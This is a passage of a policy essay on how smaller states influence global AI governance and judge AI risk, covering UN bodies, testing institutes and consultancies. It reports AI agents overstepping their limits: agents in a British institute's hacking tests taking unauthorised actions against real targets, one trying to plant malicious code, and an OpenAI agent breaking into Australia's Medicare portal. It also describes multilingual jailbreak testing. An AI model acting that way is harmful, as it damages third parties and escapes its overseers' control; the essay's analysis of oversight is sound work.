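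Australia now has a chance to influence how companies build their models. In November, after Schwab and colleagues had finished collecting their data, ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) reported that Australia was moving to make risk assessments and incident reports mandatory. If the new law only requires developers to describe their risks, they can comply by writing another document. The law would be more likely to change the models if it stated what result a test must show, which few of the provisions in the study do.

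## Whether a seat in international talks changes the outcome

A country whose market is too small to influence a developer can still try to shape rules that many countries adopt together, but it needs to be in the talks to do so. When the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A seat gives a government the chance to speak, but it is harder to find out whether this changes what the others agree to, because diplomats seldom record who proposed a clause or who had it removed.

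### Counting who takes part

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major initiatives outside the UN system, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the talks on a Council of Europe treaty. Seven of the UN's 193 member states belonged to all seven initiatives, and 118 belonged to none. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that the seven countries were the wealthy members of the G7. Only G7 members could have belonged to all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers.

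The more serious finding is that 118 states, most of them in the Global Majority, were absent. But membership is a poor measure of influence. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda counted as members because they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, whether or not they influenced its wording.

Attendance has grown quickly since then. The New Delhi declaration has 89 endorsers. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, so only about thirty UN members can have stayed away. AI also came up in 128 General Assembly speeches, up from only five speeches four years earlier, though Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) puts the number of leaders who mentioned it at 135 in 2026 and three in 2017. Most governments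 now take part in some international discussion of AI, but attending a conference commits them to less than joining an agreement does.

### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a single resolution in August 2025. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Panel reviews the science and presents its findings at the Dialogue.

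Guterres chose the Panel's forty members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

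Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks over the UN's AI Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Besides a regional balance of scientists, the bloc wanted a bigger part in nominating experts and a limited channel through which governments could guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, and the Panel is independent of governments. The bloc lost one of its main arguments even though it included more than two-thirds of the UN's members.

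Kenya may be better off without the channel to the AI Panel that it argued for, because Washington and Beijing could have used it too. Government involvement can also be slow. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, whose reports take six or seven years, while the AI Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Because these short briefs are written quickly, they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Governments on both sides also wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its forty members work mainly for American ones.

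The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July and covered seven fields, from the economy to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The September brief addressed loss of control, the main worry of people who want limits on frontier AI.

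In its second brief, in November, the Panel addressed the main worry of the access-first governments. It argued that a country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build small ones for particular tasks (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). A country with a modest budget can build a language model from an open one, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The Panel thinks money spent on data and its governance is the most reusable, but finds that investment is scarcest there.

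Nobody can prove that the Panel's membership led to this choice of subject, though forty experts from California and Beijing would probably have chosen a different one. The brief is less convincing when it suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks this way. A Ghanaian ministry that builds its own small model is no safer from a fraudster who uses a large foreign one. The Panel partly addresses this by also asking for effective guardrails on frontier models, but Ghana can't supply those.

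### What the first Dialogue recorded

The Dialogue's first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Their 18-page summary, published on 8 September, is their own account of the meeting and binds nobody. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh the risks and build the capacity to use it as well as gaining access.
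- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills affect who can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

The first two are close to what Bangladesh and the DR Congo asked for in New York two weeks later. None of the four mentions testing models before release, reporting incidents or limiting what developers may build.

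Countries seem to agree less on human rights than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three international lawyers, compared the written statements. Those from the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, but those from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to technology was the only recurring theme that the lawyers thought might lead to real commitments. The co-chairs themselves wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

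It is unclear whether developing countries' contributions produced the summary's emphasis on capacity. Participants in a workshop in Geneva complained that they couldn't see how their contributions shaped the results. According to a report by the Global Network Initiative, they concluded that international AI governance had created places to exchange views but had yet to get beyond "symbolic inclusion".

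### The Security Council and the deal between two

When the Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, nine of its fifteen members were from outside the United States, China and the European Union. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting and invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak. The French foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN.

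The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The United States and Russia each have a veto, so the UN Security Council is unlikely to pass binding rules on AI soon, however the other members vote.

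The four invited speakers disagreed on much, but each asked for more openness about incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio proposed a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. OpenAI's agents had broken into Clément Delangue's company, and he suggested requiring developers to share the full record of what an agent did.

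Two days later the United States and China announced a channel between themselves for AI incidents. The idea went back to a meeting of their presidents in May, after which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The two governments agreed to the channel, and to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe the arrangement in a few sentences.

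Bessent has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. In mid-November, with the next talks due that month, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

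Only the United States and China negotiated the arrangement, and the published texts don't entitle any other country to a warning. If another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, the American government could alert China through the new channel but would have no duty under the arrangement to tell Australia. Even China seems to have had limited influence on the agenda. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, writes that China has not publicly set out clear aims, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics.

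Other countries still gain if the channel prevents a crisis between the superpowers, but they depend on the two governments to pass on what they learn.

### Testing influence clause by clause

The Council of Europe's AI convention allows a closer look at influence because it is a treaty with binding clauses. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It adopted the convention in May 2024 after talks that included the EU and eleven non-member states, none of them African: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

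Article 3 of the convention has a fairly clear link to a non-member, the United States. The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each country choose between applying those duties and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Press reports during the talks said that the United States, backed by some allies, had pushed to leave private companies out, while the European Commission resisted. Article 3 seems to be a compromise between the two positions.

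The non-member with the most visible effect was therefore a country with frontier developers to protect. Neither the treaty nor its official explanatory report links any clause to Peru, Uruguay or Costa Rica. This is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because the report doesn't name the author of any clause and the drafters did much of their work in private. A Uruguayan diplomat, for example, may have improved a definition without either document recording it.

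One definite advantage of taking part in the talks was that all eleven states could sign the convention as soon as it opened for signature in September 2024. Kenya, which did not take part, would have to wait until the convention was in force and every party had approved an invitation.

African negotiators might have asked for a different treaty. Two months after the Council of Europe adopted its treaty, the African Union endorsed an AI strategy that names four groups of risk. Two of them are damage to the environment, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of scarce water, and harm to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. Neither has its own article in the treaty. A human rights treaty might have left out the environment even if African negotiators had helped write it, but it could reasonably have covered the loss of indigenous knowledge.

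### How priorities lose ground

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that Global Majority countries fall behind long before international talks begin, starting with schooling. In low- and middle-income countries, it reports, about 70 per cent of children cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Universities that teach AI often lack specialist staff and computing power, and many of the best graduates leave for better-paid work abroad. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so developers also have less local data to train on.

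Companies in richer countries then build the models, and their technical choices become standards that everyone else has to use. The governments of those countries write the first rules with their own companies and citizens in mind, and these rules help them keep their economic lead. Okolo and Raji observe that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles are spreading even though most Global Majority countries did not help write them. A government with few specialists may copy such a text because it is finished and respectable, even if its own regulators could never enforce it.

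This convincingly explains why the 118 states were missing. It also suggests that an invitation alone will change little, because a delegation of two can't follow seven sets of talks or test a developer's technical claims. Okolo and Raji are less convincing when they describe the imbalance as mainly Western, because by their own figures China holds almost 70 per cent of AI patents and the United States about 14 per cent. Developing countries that avoid American standards may end up with Chinese standards instead.

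The African Union's AI strategy is one example of an alternative. Dozens of African experts wrote it to address the continent's own problems. But it is guidance for African governments, and no developer has to follow it.

### The case for small groups

Some people think wide participation is part of the problem. A text that nearly 200 governments can accept tends to be vague, and the UN's equal treatment of every country makes it slow. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) supports the Dialogue but acknowledges that the universality that gives the process its legitimacy also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

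Events in 2026 give this argument some support. The United States and China went from a first conversation to an agreed channel in about four months. Oweke writes that the UN resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue was vague because governments could not agree on detailed principles. Chesterman discusses a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who argues that small, informal groups of like-minded states can sometimes agree on a norm that later spreads.

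A small group's speed is an advantage only if the group deals with the right problem. The US–China channel may help two governments avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does nothing about a model that gives bad medical advice in Kiswahili. Chesterman also doubts that states, however many are involved, are in full control, because a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. He thinks major changes in world order have usually needed a crisis.

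He allows an exception for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It began with a fairly small group of mostly rich countries, and wide participation came later. India and China stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for poorer countries' costs, and both then joined. By staying out, they changed the treaty more than many of its members did.

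They could do so because their factories might have produced enough of the chemicals to defeat the agreement's purpose. India has some of that power over an AI agreement because it is a very large market with many engineers. Peru has almost none. An equal vote at the UN is worth more to countries like Peru than to India, even if the resulting texts are weak.

### Hosts, drafters and guests

States outside the three blocs have had the most effect when they hosted a meeting or were in charge of a draft. India changed the subject of the AI summits by hosting one. Costa Rica, with Spain, led the negotiations on the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia and Sweden had led those on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to set up both. A country that runs the negotiations decides which wording the others argue about, though it can't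 impose its own views.

Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN on 23 November. Global Issues says the summit aimed to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. That aim combines reducing risk with building capacity, which governments often treat as competing priorities. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework to manage AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Barbados put oversight on the agenda, but only the larger powers can make it work.

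Pakistan and the DR Congo gained less from their seats on the Security Council. Their ministers gave some of the clearest speeches of the week, but the Council had no text for them to amend. The 134 developing countries that negotiated over the Panel could not get the channel they wanted for governments into the text, even though they had one to negotiate.

In all these cases the visible effect was on an agenda or an institution, and none forced a developer to test a model or report an accident. The first attempt to go further at the UN will probably come when the Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. They have to lead talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, in time for a UN review in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's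 *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Incident reporting would be a sensible first priority. Even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for it, and the United States has already accepted the principle with China. The co-chairs could propose that any government that learns of a serious incident should warn every country whose systems it affects. The United States may call that global governance, but it would then have to explain why China should get a warning but not Australia.

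## Whether a state can assess AI risk for itself

A warning about an AI incident is useful only to a government that can judge how serious the incident is. When OpenAI told Australia in September 2026 that one of its agents had got into a government website, officials took five days to confirm that the site had a security flaw. Few states could have confirmed the flaw faster, and many have no one assigned to do this work.

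### What a government needs in order to judge a model

A government needs people who can read technical evidence and see what it doesn't prove. If a developer reports that its model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests, they have to ask which requests, in which languages, and how hard the testers tried to get round the refusals.

These people need access to the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that testing many safety properties requires examining the model's internal workings, not just typing in questions and reading the answers. Testers of dangerous skills may also want the developer to switch off the filters that block harmful requests, because a filter can hide what the model is able to do. The developer decides whether to allow this, unless the US government decides first, as it did in June.

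Even a model that anyone can download needs computers to run on. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Cloud companies usually charge in dollars, so testing a model costs more when the local currency falls.

A test also needs a method, meaning a set of questions, rules for scoring the answers and a procedure that others could repeat. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

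Some of the relevant evidence is secret. An intelligence agency may know that a criminal group is trying to use AI against a port, which makes a model's hacking ability a more urgent risk than its test score suggests. Engineers without security clearance can't see that information, and the intelligence officers who can see it may know little about AI models.

The findings then have to reach a minister. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in November with its letter to the prime minister. An institute several levels down in an industry ministry may find it harder to get a minister's attention.

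### The institutes and their network

Ten institutes belong to an international network that dates from November 2024. They come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, according to AISI (2026). India is not on the list. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name and now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science of testing.

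The members have published three joint tests. One examined whether safeguards hold in different languages, and a later one examined AI agents. They differ widely in whether they have run models themselves or worked on the answers that another institute's tests produced:

| Country | Models it has run | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Frontier models, some with safety filters off | Led the agent test with Singapore |
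| Singapore | Two open models in all ten languages of the multilingual test | Wrote the guides that other institutes used to check answers |
| Japan | Its own run of the multilingual test, in Japanese | Checked answers in the multilingual test |
| Australia | Its own run of the multilingual test, in Mandarin | Published a study of risks from interacting agents |
| South Korea | Its own variation of the agent test | Checked answers in the multilingual test |
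| Canada | None in the multilingual test | Checked answers in the multilingual test |
| Kenya | None on record in the joint tests | Checked answers in Kiswahili, later designed tasks for the agent test |
| India | Not a member of the network | |

The UK has unusual access to models. In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of Mythos, which most governments could not use at the time. The joint multilingual test used models that anyone can download, so taking part gave the other institutes no special access.

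An institute can make up for a small staff by using outside researchers. Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the multilingual test, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Gradient Institute, an outside body, produced the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, the study of interacting agents, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

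Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. An institute that finds a dangerous fault usually cannot force the developer to fix it. It can tell the developer, publish its findings or persuade a minister to step in, and the first two may be quicker.

### What the British institute found

AISI's *Incident Report* is the best example of a government discovering a risk for itself. In July 2026 the institute tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

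In ten of the runs, agents took nineteen unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a reliable failure rate because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. AISI does not yet know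 how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. But AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself, and it admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and plans a review by METR, an independent evaluation group.

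This kind of testing is therefore dangerous as well as expensive. A new institute that ran the same experiment without a security team might have found out about the malicious code only when the stranger who received it reported it.

### A safety test in ten languages

The multilingual test was safer and much cheaper to repeat. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes also examined whether an AI model can be trusted to mark the answers.

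The institutes started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and 148 concerned privacy. Another 100 each dealt with violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some prompts were harmless, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. The institutes translated the set into nine languages, though some languages got only part of it. A third model judged each answer, and people who knew the language checked its judgments and overruled it when they disagreed.

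Every language scored within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. One model gave acceptable answers more than 80 per cent of the time, and the other more than 60 per cent. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks and strongest at protecting intellectual property. Mandarin and Japanese also scored slightly below English, so the gap isn't limited to languages with little training data.

The checkers also noticed patterns in particular languages:

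| Pattern in the answers | Languages that the checkers named |
|---|---|
| A warning, followed by some harmful instructions anyway | Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu |
| More invented or meaningless text | Farsi, Kiswahili, Telugu |
| Indirect refusals, because a flat no would seem rude | Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean |
| Words from other languages mixed in | All except English and French |

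A Kenyan official who saw only the average score would conclude that the models were nearly as safe in Kiswahili as in English. The first two patterns are more worrying. An automatic judge may score a warning followed by part of the instructions as a refusal, and Vij and colleagues conclude that people still need to check such mixed answers.

The results are only a rough guide. They come from one run per language, few people checked each one, and neither model is at the frontier today. Some translated prompts kept English names, which may have affected the models' responses. A ministry should probably trust the patterns more than the exact size of the gap with English.

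### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Australia had an AI safety institute and a well-regarded cybersecurity agency, but neither detected the OpenAI agent that got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

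The agent was internal, lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read some program files and settings and created a small test file.

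OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On the same day, GovTech Review reported on the Australian institute's study of agent risks, but the institute did not hear about the breach until five weeks later.

OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

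Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said investigators did not believe the agent had seen personal information, but were still checking whether it had affected other government systems. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, was helping them. OpenAI had also found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

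The government could repair its own portal, investigate and complain. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken far too long to report the breach. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that another executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new security measures. When a journalist asked in November whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

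The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit a new kind of incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how new it was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review also accepts that developers know the most about how their models behave, and that Australia will still need their cooperation.

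The Australian government has accepted all eighteen of the review's recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it plans to create a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks, and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do this work: "Where are those people in the plan?" A new law could give the institute access to a model, but the institute would still have to hire people who can assess it.

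### How far a small state can rely on others

A country such as Peru might reasonably question whether to test models that Britain already tests. A model's ability to find software flaws is much the same in Peru as in Britain, so ten institutes that measured it separately would mostly repeat one another's work. They would also compete for the same few specialists, and each would take the same risk that AISI took in July.

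Sharing has already helped governments that had no access to Mythos. Without AISI's April evaluation, they would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's own account of the model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that the network also share information about threats and help teams that respond to crises across borders, though it acknowledges that the members did not design the network for political action.

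A state can also do much to improve its security without testing frontier models. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government has advised its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. The Medicare breach fits this advice, because a public website that carries out a stranger's instructions without a password has an ordinary security problem, whether the stranger is a person or an AI agent.

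But that flaw was in an Australian system, and a British evaluation of the agent would not have found it. Foreign tests on simulated networks can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether Ghana's mobile money system would withstand an attack. Foreign tests may also leave out the languages a country uses. Nobody outside East Africa has much reason to pay for regular tests in Kiswahili, and there may be no tests at all in languages with fewer speakers.

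Other countries' testers may also withhold the information a buyer most needs. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual test but report the results as "Model A" and "Model B". A health ministry choosing between them can see that one gave many more acceptable answers, but not which one. Anonymity may make developers more willing to cooperate, but anyone could download these two models, so the testers didn't need permission to run them.

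Political pressure on the tester is harder to show. AISI depends on developers to switch off their filters, and Adan and colleagues cite earlier research that such dependence can discourage researchers from reporting findings that might lose them future access. The British government also has a motive to soften bad news about American models, because it wants American support for its G20 plan. There is no sign that it has done so. AISI named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and also published its own mistakes. A country that relies on Britain is still assuming that a future British government will be as open.

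Joining the tests doesn't remove this dependence. In the agent test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and co-authored the report, but there is no record that they ran a model. Singapore ran the main tests, while France and South Korea ran versions of their own, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

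Adan and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern. They distinguish the authority to design a test from control over the computers, data, money and model access it needs. In twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, researchers who controlled the design but not those resources were never more than partly independent. For instance, they might choose the questions but need free computing credits to run the test, which the provider could withdraw.

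Twelve projects is a small sample, and some roles may have existed without being documented. The division of work can also be sensible, since Kenyans know more than Singaporeans about fraud in Kenya and gain little from operating the servers. It becomes a problem when Kenya wants to repeat a test, for example because a developer has updated a model that Kenyan hospitals use. Repeating the test is fairly easy if the model can be downloaded, because the prompts and testing software from the multilingual exercise are public. But if only the developer can run the model, Kenya needs the developer's permission each time.

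So Peru can get most of its knowledge about what frontier models can do from outside testers, if they name the models and publish enough detail to check. It has to find out for itself how a model behaves in Spanish and Quechua as Peruvians use them, which public services depend on the model, and what an agent has done on a Peruvian network.

### The least a small country would need

A team of about ten could do this local work and read other countries' evaluations critically. It would not attempt the kind of hacking test that AISI ran.

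| Job | Posts |
|---|---|
| Head of the team, with direct access to a minister | 1 |
| Analysts who read foreign evaluations and repeat some tests | 3 |
| Language testing | 2 |
| Incident response, alongside the national cybersecurity team | 2 |
| Contact with the intelligence agencies | 1 |
| Advice to ministries on contracts and safety terms | 1 |

Putting the multilingual test's 699 prompts to two models produces 1,398 answers in each language. If two people each spend five minutes on every answer, checking takes about 233 hours per language, or six weeks of one person's time. A country that tested two languages four times a year would need roughly one full-time checker. The person in the other language post would rewrite the prompts to fit local crimes, names and customs, since Vij and colleagues found that literal translation isn't good enough.

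The cost depends mainly on local pay. The ten posts would cost $600,000 a year at $60,000 each, including overheads, or $1.5 million at $150,000 each. Rented computers and outside language experts would add $200,000, for a total of roughly $800,000 to $1.7 million. These figures are assumptions, not drawn from any institute's accounts, and $60,000 a post may be too little to keep an engineer whom a frontier developer wants to hire. Neighbouring countries could share some of the cost. Kenya and Tanzania, for instance, could use the same Kiswahili tests.

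Ten people could not watch a government's networks day and night. They would need an existing cybersecurity team to pass on alerts, and a rule about which incidents go to the minister at once. They would also need agreements with larger institutes, made before a crisis, that entitle them to see results with the models named.

The cheapest improvement is an emergency contact address that every large developer knows and that someone checks at night. In Australia it would have saved a day and a half, and a rule for alerting the prime minister's office could have saved most of the following week. Neither would have shortened the twelve weeks before OpenAI sent its email, so Australia also wants a legal deadline for the company.

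## What foreign experts and consultancies do to national judgement

A government without its own AI experts usually relies on the judgement of outsiders. In May 2026 members of South Africa's parliament asked whether the government had the skills to lead policy on AI. "The truth of the matter is we don't," answered Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Ministers in many other countries could have said the same. Outside advice may be the best that a small ministry can get, but the adviser also influences which risks the ministry worries about and which remedies it considers.

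### Who gives the advice and who pays for it

| Adviser | What the government gets | Who usually pays | What the adviser may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancies, such as Deloitte | Extra staff and a finished document | The government | More contracts, including contracts to install AI |
| Aid agencies and international organisations, such as Germany's GIZ or UNESCO | Experts, money and a standard method | Foreign taxpayers and member states | Wider use of their own standards |
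| AI companies, such as OpenAI | Technology, training and inside knowledge | The company at first, often the government later | Customers, data centres and lighter rules |
| Safety researchers | Analysis of severe risks | Philanthropists | Government action on the risks they study |

Some organisations fit more than one row. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, advises governments in dozens of countries and often places its own staff inside them. Its biggest donor in recent years has been Larry Ellison's foundation. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments. The institute says that it and Oracle are separate, but ministers should still know about this funding when the institute advises them to move public records to the cloud.

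A government has more control over an adviser it pays itself. Australia got a partial refund from Deloitte because it was the customer. A ministry can't ask for a refund on advice that a foreign donor paid for, and the adviser's next contract may depend more on the donor's opinion than on the ministry's.

### How advice changes a decision

Advisers influence a government's conclusions when they choose which questions it asks. A ministry that asks how to get ready for AI will end up with a list of things to build, while one that asks which public services should never depend on a foreign model may decide against some uses of AI. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure. It is useful for comparing countries, but UNESCO designed it to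 put into practice an ethics recommendation from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. An official who answered every question carefully could learn a great deal about internet access but very little about the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

Advisers also bring templates. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, explains why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. Some copy because a funder or a more powerful body expects it. Others copy because they are unsure what to do and a model used by a respected organisation looks safe. Professionals with the same training also tend to recommend the same things. A ministry may feel all three pressures if it has a foreign donor, a year to write an AI strategy, and a consultant who has just written one for a neighbouring country.

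Copying can work well. DiMaggio and Powell cite Japan, which in the late nineteenth century modelled its courts and police on France's and its navy on Britain's. But Japan sent its own officials abroad to study the originals, so the people who ran the new institutions understood what they had copied.

An adviser's choice of evidence is harder for a minister to notice. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, beliefs about causes and standards for judging evidence, and who want the same policy. These networks gain influence when politicians face a technical problem they don't understand. In the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, which Haas had studied, Algeria at first suspected that rich countries wanted to use pollution rules to hold back its industry, much as Pakistan now suspects that AI safety rules could become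 gatekeeping. Algeria became more supportive after marine scientists gained influence in its government. This is a good way for a country to change its mind if the scientists are right, as they largely were about the Mediterranean, but no one in the network is likely to point out a mistake they all share.

In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that heavy use of consultancies makes governments less able to do the work themselves. Civil servants learn by doing difficult work, so a department that contracts it out has less experience to draw on next time and more reason to hire the same firm. It also loses the skill it needs to judge the firm's work. Defenders of consultancies reply that governments hire them because the skills are already missing. Both can be true of a new AI ministry, which may hire consultants because it lacks skills and then fail to develop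 them because the consultants do the work.

### Who helped to write Rwanda's and Ghana's strategies

Rwanda and Ghana both name the outside organisations that helped with their AI strategies. Rwanda's national AI policy, which its cabinet approved in 2023, credits GIZ's programme FAIR Forward and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit based in the United States and Europe. Ghana's ministry of communications listed the same two on the strategy it completed in 2022, along with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that also has companies as members. FAIR Forward spends German aid money on AI in several African and Asian countries, including on open data in local languages.

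Both documents have sections on skills, infrastructure, data and the use of AI in government, and both propose a new body called the Responsible AI Office. Two governments could have chosen the same topics independently, since any AI strategy needs skills and data, but they are unlikely to have also chosen the same name for the same office. The shared drafters are the obvious explanation.

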